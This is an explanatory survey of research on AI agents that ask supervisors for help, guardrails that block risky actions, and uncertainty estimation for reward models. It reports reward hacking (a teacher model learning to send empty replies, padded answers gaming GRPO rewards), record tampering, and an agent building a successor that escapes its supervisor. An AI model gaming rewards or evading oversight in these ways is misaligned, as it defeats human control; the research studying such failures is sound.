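Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency with three clients. Each restaurant recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the supervisor says "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the evidence is more than 100 to 1 that somebody is using the wrong probabilities.

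With α set to 10^−14, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients want a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations. It could be very cautious about the rest. At step 1,000 of one run, for example, the shortlisted models assigned one combination of choices probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the learner used the lowest, 11%.

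The proven limit on queries is far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which a run of 32,768 steps couldn't reach even if the learner asked every time. Cohen and colleagues call the α^−3 in the limit unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. They suggest that watching the supervisor for a while before acting would help, because the true model would then usually start with much more weight.

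The guarantee about unlikely events is just as loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model and an α of 0.01, the supervisor's own chance of causing an event must be below about 10^−345 before the formula gives a meaningful limit on the learner's chance of causing it, even for a single step. In practice, the guarantee is useful only for things the supervisor would never do.

Even that promise depends on realizability, which held in the travel agency by construction, and on choosing an α well below the prior weight of the true model. Nobody knows that weight without knowing the true model, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general advice on estimating it.

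### When the risks multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian posteriors because they are hard to compute in complex environments. In its model, the payoff of an action is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

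Small risks lower the product of the payoffs much more than they lower the average. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average shortfall per step go to zero, but Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall, compared with the supervisor, to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

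The agent never observes a payoff, since nobody sees the probability of a disaster, only whether it happens. It learns only what the supervisor would do in the cases it asks about. To carry an answer over to other cases, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current case, x′ is an earlier one, m gives the supervisor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The formula means that an action the supervisor chose in a similar case is nearly as safe now, and the extra risk shrinks as the cases get more similar. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be sound for a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same.

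### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalization isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of queries an algorithm makes grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in some environments the supervisor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In their construction, the cases are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The environment's designer cuts the range into equal sections and picks the right action for each section independently. The right action carries no risk. The wrong one carries no risk at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle, where it is L divided by twice the number of sections. The right action can therefore switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer the right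 action in neighboring ones.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million cases. The designer uses 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 of them never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and will be wrong in about half of them. That comes to around 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

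The designer has to choose the number of sections carefully. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 61% chance or better. But whenever the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of cases, there is a number of sections in between at which the agent fails. The cases don't have to come in any special order, and knowing L and all the cases in advance wouldn't help the agent.

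### What restores the guarantee

The construction needs a supervisor whose policy can switch back and forth as many times as the designer likes. Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the supervisor's and one of two conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that a hostile environment can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer after every guess.
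- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. Smoothing means that the environment picks a probability distribution for the next case instead of the case itself, and can't give any region more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution.

The guessing game with a hidden cutoff has a VC dimension of only 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because a hostile environment can always choose a number inside the remaining gap and make the learner wrong again. Smoothing prevents this because the environment can't keep choosing numbers inside a shrinking gap.

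The algorithm asks for help in two situations. First, it asks at random moments and lowers the weight of every policy that would have given the wrong answer, which keeps the number of wrong actions down. Second, it uses the weights to propose an action, and asks if the current situation is too different from every earlier case in which the supervisor, when asked, chose that action. When it doesn't ask, local generalization limits the harm a wrong action can do. With few wrong actions and little harm from each, the total extra risk goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

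How well the second kind of query works depends on the measure of distance. If the agent compares pixels, the cloudy tank looks almost identical to the cloudy woods that the supervisor labeled "no tank", so the agent can propose the same answer without asking. Local generalization technically rules out such a measure, because it requires two photos to be far apart if an answer that is safe for one is disastrous for the other. But somebody has to supply a measure that meets this requirement, and that takes knowing beforehand which differences between photos matter, as darkening the training photos does.

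### Earning reward as well as staying safe

The 2024 model covers only catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions affect its next state. The agent never resets and must also earn reward, and there can be infinitely many states.

They compare the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier researchers judged agents only on how well they acted in the states they had reached. An agent in Hell would get a perfect score by that standard, because none of its actions there affect its reward.

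The proof splits the agent's lost reward into the loss from being in worse states than the supervisor would be and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Plaut and colleagues showed that the total loss is at most T + 1 times the agent's total extra risk in a corresponding catastrophe problem, where T is the number of steps. Because this extra risk goes to zero, so does the lost reward per step. The same algorithm works for both problems. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent in an infinite world with irreversible errors.

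The number of queries grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. This is slower than linear growth in T, but often not by much.

| Dimensions | Approximate queries in a million steps, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

Language models' internal descriptions have thousands of dimensions, so an agent that used them to measure distance could ask for help at almost every step. The limit on lost reward grows at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and know the class of policies in advance. They expect that a stock of examples from the supervisor would considerably reduce the number of queries.

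### Pessimism instead of distance

The method in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) needs no measure of distance. Real rewards in the model always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds in which the reward can fall to −L, a large negative number. Long experience of good rewards makes such worlds look improbable. But when something happens for the first time, experience can't rule out that it leads to disaster. A supervisor takes over if the agent's expected future reward, averaged so that it stays on the same scale, falls to −1 or below.

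With L set to 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this even if the agent expects the maximum reward otherwise, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The agent also hands control to a supervisor at random moments to learn strategies it wouldn't have tried. The probability of a random handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does about as well as its best supervisor on almost all steps. They also proved that when the agent acts on its own, it is never the first to cause an event with a sufficiently short description. L must double for each extra bit of description length. The supervisors only have to know a safe action in each situation, which is easier than recognizing every dangerous one.

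The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. This makes realizability a mild assumption, but no computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it would avoid achievements beyond its supervisors' abilities. It might also build a successor without its restraint, and a supervisor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

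### Blocking an action instead of handing it over

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a shortlist like the imitator's for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. Several theories about the world are compatible with the data, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their risk estimates can hide a danger that the correct theory predicts. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but if the guardrail always used it, any far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories with enough posterior weight.

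Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give an action a 1%, 2% and 50% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is 6.2%, so a guardrail that compares this average with a 10% limit would allow the action. A guardrail that compares the highest estimate on the shortlist with the same limit would block it if the third theory were on the shortlist.

Bengio and colleagues proved two main versions of the bound. The first is for data that are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The guardrail can then pick the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. The second allows the data to depend on the agent's past actions. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability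 at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the shortlisted theories is never below the true risk. Both assume realizability.

The experiment used a gambling machine with ten options, where an unusually high reward makes the machine explode and ends the game. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 hidden rules determined the rewards. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked very little. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging. With equal prior weights, there is no meaningful guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, which excludes much of the tested range.

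The risk limit must also be very low. Even a guardrail that used the true rule often let the machine explode when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

The shortlist does have an advantage when no amount of data can separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α, both probably stay on the shortlist. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block tampering before it has ever happened.

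Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the guardrail into a plan for a system that withholds a prediction when releasing it appears to add too much danger compared with staying silent. They argue that if training never rewards predictions for their consequences, it is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. But their guarantee applies to the best estimate of danger that the data support, not to the actual danger, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The guardrail can therefore miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, even if everything works as designed.

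### Imitation without questions in today's models

Developers of language models already use a form of imitation, but the model never asks for help. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor has too little data there to rule out things that people would never do, so it gives them some probability, and reinforcement learning can then push the model towards them.

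Researchers trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student replied cheerfully. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They tested two limits on how far the teacher could stray from the base model. Under the looser limit, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 89% of the time. The tighter limit still let the teacher switch to behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and it also led to many empty messages.

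In theory, an imitator that asks for help would close this loophole. As long as the true model stays on its shortlist, it never gives an action a higher probability than the supervisor does, so the penalty is at least as strong as one measured directly against the supervisor. But the exact method requires far too much computation, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation and no leading language model trained this way. They thought an ensemble might be a step toward one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that its members cover all the important explanations of the data.

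## Estimating uncertainty in neural networks to choose what to ask

Cohen and colleagues hold ensembles to a strict standard because they are concerned with catastrophes. Most researchers who use ensembles have a more modest aim, such as choosing which of a million cases to label with a budget for 10,000 labels. An uncertainty estimate that points to the wrong case usually wastes one label, so a rough estimate is enough if it ranks cases usefully.

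Nobody can list all the settings of a network's nine billion weights that fit a set of labels, which is a good argument for approximate methods. There is also evidence that such methods can roughly rank predictions by reliability. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes an ensemble of five models that predict which of two answers a simulated rater will prefer. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons where its members disagreed least, but on only 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. It was wrong on 24.3% of comparisons overall, so having someone check the most disputed tenth would catch about 17% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. This helps in choosing which comparisons to label, but it would be a poor safety guarantee because the check would miss about five out of six errors.

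### Training several networks, or parts of them

The simplest estimator is a deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. The labels force the networks to give similar outputs on the training cases, but elsewhere the outputs depend partly on each network's starting weights. Some developers also give each network its own random resample of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as an easier alternative to Bayesian methods, which are hard to apply to large networks, and tested them on the large photo collection ImageNet. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

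Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. If the network processes the same input 20 times, each time with different units switched off, its outputs differ slightly, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. The paper showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, although later researchers found that the approximation can be very poor.

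Other methods copy only part of the network. A reward model built from a language model first turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes them. A small network called a head then turns the embedding into a score. Developers can train many heads on one shared embedding, so the part of the model that needs the most computation runs only once. The version in *RewardUQ* has 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. A penalty can keep each head close to its random starting weights so that the heads stay different. Because the heads share an embedding, their scores can't differ over anything it leaves out.

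Adapters vary more of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, built from two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices for a rank-16 correction have only 131,072 in total. The members of an adapter ensemble can therefore compute different embeddings without each storing a full copy of the model, but the ensemble still has to run the whole model once per adapter.

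### A network with an extra input

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label a 50% chance because people disagree about the drawing or because the network lacks data. Its joint prediction of the labels that two randomly chosen people would give can distinguish these cases, but the 50% alone can't.

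| Labels from two people | If people disagree | If the network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 25% | 50% |
| rabbit, duck | 25% | 0% |
| duck, rabbit | 25% | 0% |
| duck, duck | 25% | 50% |

In the last column, one label is enough to predict the next, so it is worth asking for, while in the middle column one label gives no information about the next. Osband and colleagues proved that a network can predict single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

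An epistemic neural network makes joint predictions by taking an extra input z, called the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a complete set of predictions, as if from a different member of an ensemble. If the output changes with z, more data could reduce the uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the member's number.

Osband and colleagues also designed a cheap version called the epinet, a small network that can be added to one that is already trained:

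output = base(x) + learned(features of x, z) + fixed(features of x, z)

The fixed part has random weights that never change, which are there to make the output vary with z. Suppose the correct output for a training case is 1.0 and the base network contributes nothing. If the fixed part gives 0.3 for one value of z and −0.2 for another, the learned part has to add 0.7 and 1.2 respectively, so that both outputs are 1.0. On an unfamiliar case, the learned part has not been trained to cancel these differences, so the outputs will usually vary.

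On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a base network barely changed the accuracy of single predictions, but made joint predictions better than those of a 100-member ensemble. The whole system had fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which the epinet's fixed part takes the original input instead of the base network's features, so disagreement among the epinet's predictions can reflect details that the base network has discarded.

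### Turning disagreement into a range

Each of these methods gives K scores for an answer instead of one. *RewardUQ* uses their mean r as the reward estimate and their standard deviation u as the uncertainty:

r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( [(r₁ − r)² + … + (r_K − r)²] / (K − 1) )

The reward interval is r ± βu, where a larger β gives a wider, more conservative interval. If five models score an answer 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.5, then r is 2.0 and u is 0.5. With β set to 2, which RewardUQ uses for head ensembles and dropout, the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.0.

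This range can mislead with preference data, where only the difference between two scores matters. If one model scores a pair of answers 2.0 and 0.5 and another scores them 7.0 and 5.5, the models agree completely about the pair. Yet the standard deviation of the first answer's score is about 3.5, which suggests high uncertainty. RewardUQ therefore adds a training penalty that pulls scores toward zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step. Another solution is to measure disagreement about the predicted choice instead of the score.

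### Measuring disagreement in bits

A learner choosing a question could simply pick a case where the average prediction is close to 50%, but that would include cases on which raters are evenly split. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) gives a measure that avoids this, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is how much the label is expected to reveal about which model is right:

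information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Suppose two equally plausible models give the first answer a 95% and a 5% chance of being preferred. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone is fairly confident, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the label should provide the difference, about 0.71 bits, in information about which model is right. If both models give 50%, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the label provides no such information. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses this measure to choose galaxy images for people to classify, describes the ideal case as confident disagreement between models.

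A common shortcut is to use the variance of the models' predictions, which is also zero when they agree. However, variance and expected information can rank questions differently. Predictions of 50% and 60% have the same variance as predictions of 90% and 100%, but a label provides about seven times as much information on average in the second case, because it could rule out the model that predicted 100%.

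BALD can waste labels when developers collect them in batches, as they usually do. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that the usual method adds up the scores of individual cases, so ten near-copies of one informative case can fill a batch, although one label would do for all of them. A deeper problem is that information about a model's parameters isn't always needed. As *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues, BALD's scores don't account for which inputs the model will have to handle. If the models happen to disagree about wind, BALD can't avoid the questions about wind patterns that Soares worried about.

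### Optimism and pessimism

The same uncertainty estimate can justify opposite actions. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 2.0, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.0, and answer B has an estimated reward of 1.6, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.6. An optimistic system ranks answers by the top of the interval and chooses B, which could turn out to be better. A pessimistic system ranks them by the bottom and chooses A. Li and colleagues' agent was optimistic when it assumed that an unknown edge in its network had zero cost, while Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is pessimistic.

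Optimism about uncertain rewards is useful when the learner can collect new labels. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, trains the language model on the raised estimate, and then collects a new comparison. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly gives a bonus to comparisons with an uncertain outcome. If a response looked good only because its reward was uncertain, the new comparison can correct the estimate. Without new labels, the bonus would train the language model to produce the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

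Pessimism suits a system that has to act on the labels it has. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Before choosing, the method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score, to stop the system from picking a strange answer that the reward model has scored too highly. This works only if the uncertainty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

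Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both attitudes from one distribution of possible rewards. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is

optimistic: μ + σ² / (2τ)  pessimistic: μ − σ² / (2τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an adversary that can replace the estimated rewards with worse ones, but is penalized more the further it departs from the estimate. When τ is very large, the adversary can barely change the rewards, and the adjusted reward is just the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adjusted reward becomes the lowest score from any model in the ensemble.

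The bell-curve assumption matters when only a minority of models detect a problem. Suppose eight models score an answer 3 and two score it −1, so the mean is 2.2. With τ at 0.25, the exact pessimistic reward is about −0.6, but the bell-curve formula gives about −3.5, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution can't be determined from a handful of models. Even the variance is hard to estimate. The estimate's typical relative error is 71% with five models, and the same calculation gives 32% with 20 and 14% with 100.

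*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to its starting point while it trained on a fixed dataset made reward hacking worse when it later trained on fresh answers. Developers often assume that this kind of caution makes the later training safer. The paper tested the assumption using three bootstrapped reward models. Staying close to the starting point is different from subtracting uncertainty from a score, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more pessimistic method is safer.

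### Choosing which pair to show a rater

Using disagreement within an ensemble to choose what to ask people goes back at least to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They trained agents on people's choices between short clips of behavior. Their system generated many pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict which clip people would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this method "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They wrote that, ideally, the system would calculate how useful each answer would be.

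Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use the same rule with a much larger model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model has about nine billion parameters and a main head that gives the usual score. They add 100 pairs of small networks, and each pair has one fixed random network and one trainable network, as in the epinet. An index Z selects the main head when it is 0 and one of the pairs when it is between 1 and 100. The pairs add less than 5% to the parameter count.

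For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 answers, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of the 100 small network pairs predicts the probability that a rater would choose one answer over the other.
3. The system sends the rater the pair of answers with the highest variance in this probability.
4. After a batch of 64 prompts, the rater's choices update the main head and the rest of the reward model. They then update the 100 trainable networks separately, without changing the shared part of the model.

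Shifted scores don't affect the system, because it measures disagreement about choices. In one example prompt, the task was to identify the sentiment of a comment about water intake. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater would have to decide what the comment means. The rater in these experiments was a reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues report needing about a tenth of the usual number of labels.

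With so many heads, the system can estimate variance far better than an ensemble of five. But the heads share an embedding, and Asghari and colleagues leave modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model to future work. The system also doesn't choose the prompts. It can find the most informative pair of answers to a given prompt, but if the language model writes 16 answers with the same flaw, comparing any two of them won't reveal it.

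### Tracking uncertainty one answer at a time

Ensembles have another drawback in active learning. Each new label changes which question is best to ask next, so the developer has to keep retraining every member. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this repeated retraining with a method called Preference EKF. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the reward model's weights, and each rater's answer is a measurement.

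The filter has to store the uncertainty in every weight and how those uncertainties are related. For a network with 5,000 weights, that would take a table with 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik instead train the network briefly on a few initial labels, find the 200 directions in which its weights moved most, and track uncertainty only along those directions. This reduces the table to 40,000 entries. To choose a question, the method draws 100 sets of weights from its current estimate and picks the pair of clips with the highest mutual information. It then updates the estimate using only the newest answer.

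Preference EKF was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and mazes, with 60 questions per task. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and fit the preferences in held-out comparisons at least as well. It remained the best method when limited to five samples, so its advantage didn't come only from drawing more of them. Of the three measures tested for choosing questions, mutual information was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions.

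The labels came from the tasks' true rewards with random noise added, which is the situation the filter is designed for. The filter represents uncertainty as a bell curve around one best set of weights, so it poorly represents two rival explanations that lie far apart. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many different people, none of the methods predicted them well. The test networks had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a large language model.

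### Discounting scores during training

A third design uses uncertainty after the labels have been collected, to decide how much the language model should learn from each score. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

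*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one bad score can distort training. Its example prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8.0, while a padded answer full of buzzwords gets 20.0 and raises the mean of the four answers to 9.0. The padded answer's advantage is 1.66 and the good answer's is −0.15, so training would encourage padding and discourage the good answer.

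Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each reward, and they convert the width of the range into a noise variance. They subtract the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate how much of it is real, and call the result the signal variance. The new advantage is

[signal variance / (signal variance + this answer's noise variance)] × (reward − mean) / √(signal variance)

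If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, a big improvement. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. The method reduces the weight of the unreliable reward but still includes it in the mean, so the good answer remains below average.

It is also unclear what kind of uncertainty the width represents. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Bayesian reward models, which estimate epistemic uncertainty, from models that predict the variance of the reward, which mainly capture disagreement among people. Pan and colleagues' model is closer to the second kind, because it learns how widely rewards vary for similar answers instead of comparing several models. It could therefore give a wide range to an answer that raters know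 well but disagree about, and more labels wouldn't narrow that range.

On three preference datasets, Pan and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the rewards for the half of the test answers it was most confident about. Their method explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for a deep ensemble. This is good evidence that the ranges identify reliable scores on familiar kinds of answers. Pan and colleagues don't report training a language model with the new advantages, so whether the method prevents reward hacking remains untested.

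### Comparing the methods

Researchers usually test one estimator in one setting, so it is hard to know which to use. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head, which calculates uncertainty from how well the training data cover an answer. The dropout version trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and rates an answer higher the more its probability rose during training.

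The training data came from three collections of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test was RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. Testing adapters and dropout on models above 4 billion parameters would have taken too much compute.

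RewardUQ counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let w be the share of predictions that are right, C the share that are confident and right, and F the share that are confident and wrong. The main score is

C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model that is right 80% of the time, with 40% of its predictions confident and right and 5% confident and wrong, scores about 0.34. An equally accurate model that is confident about everything scores about 0.40, so the more careful model doesn't always score higher. RewardUQ reduces this problem by screening out poorly calibrated settings before choosing the best version of each method.

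The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble both rely on a fixed embedding, and they improved greatly when it came from a model already trained to judge answers. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the embedding as they learn. Most earlier studies used general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated how well simple heads can perform.

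Larger models brought diminishing returns, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident errors didn't fall as fast as their confident correct answers rose. The calibration results are less clear. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, but were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were sure. At 32 billion parameters, the error in the bounds from the ensemble of heads rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

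RewardUQ evaluated the uncertainty estimates but didn't use them to choose questions or train a language model. Its results indicate that a well-chosen starting model is likely to help a developer more than a cleverer estimator, but they don't show which estimator is best for choosing questions.

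## Training language models to say what they do not know

A third view is that a pretrained language model already carries information about the limits of its knowledge, and that the warning signal should come from this information. Developers can read it out, or train the model to include it in its answers, without a version space or an ensemble. The importance of the starting model in *RewardUQ* fits this view.

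Pretraining gives some reason to expect a language model's probabilities to reflect what it does not know. It trains the model to predict text and penalizes it for giving the actual next word a low probability. If the model can't tell when somebody was born, it does best to spread its probability over many dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that if a model's high probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so ordinary training should correct them. They reprint a chart from OpenAI in which the pretrained version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

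In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could also judge whether their answers were true. Those models are obsolete, and developers now do much more training after pretraining, so the result is a reason to try the idea rather than evidence about current systems.

### Reading the signal out

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. This measure can fail with models that reason before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that such a model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so the answer already has a high probability by the time the model writes it. Kadavath and colleagues used a variant called P(True), in which they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false,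 and measured the probability the model gave to "true".

Stated confidence is simpler still to obtain, because the model writes it out. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts the model to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). This works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden from users. But the model generates its stated confidence as it does any other text, so the result depends on the prompt and on what the developer has rewarded.

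A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers train the probe on answers that they have marked right or wrong. The probe that Damani and colleagues tested takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer and converts it to a probability with the same σ function that reward models use. It ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance, but it was about the simplest probe possible.

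Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 *Nature* paper, asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" come out like this:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
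| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Treating each wording as a separate answer gives shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 2.25 bits. But the first three wordings differ only in style. The method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This grouping gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 1.16 bits. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would have been zero, whatever the wording.

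It would also be zero if all ten had meant Sydney. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked how often samples agree on a wrong answer. They tested two models on 100 trivia questions, with three extra samples per question. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. An ensemble whose members all rely on brightness fails in the same way.

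In that comparison, stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77–79% for agreement between samples. Those figures are rough because there were so few errors. Stated confidence was also sensitive to phrasing. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with an equivalent prompt, the stated confidence for 4–9% of them crossed an 80% cutoff, so a system using that cutoff would have treated them differently.

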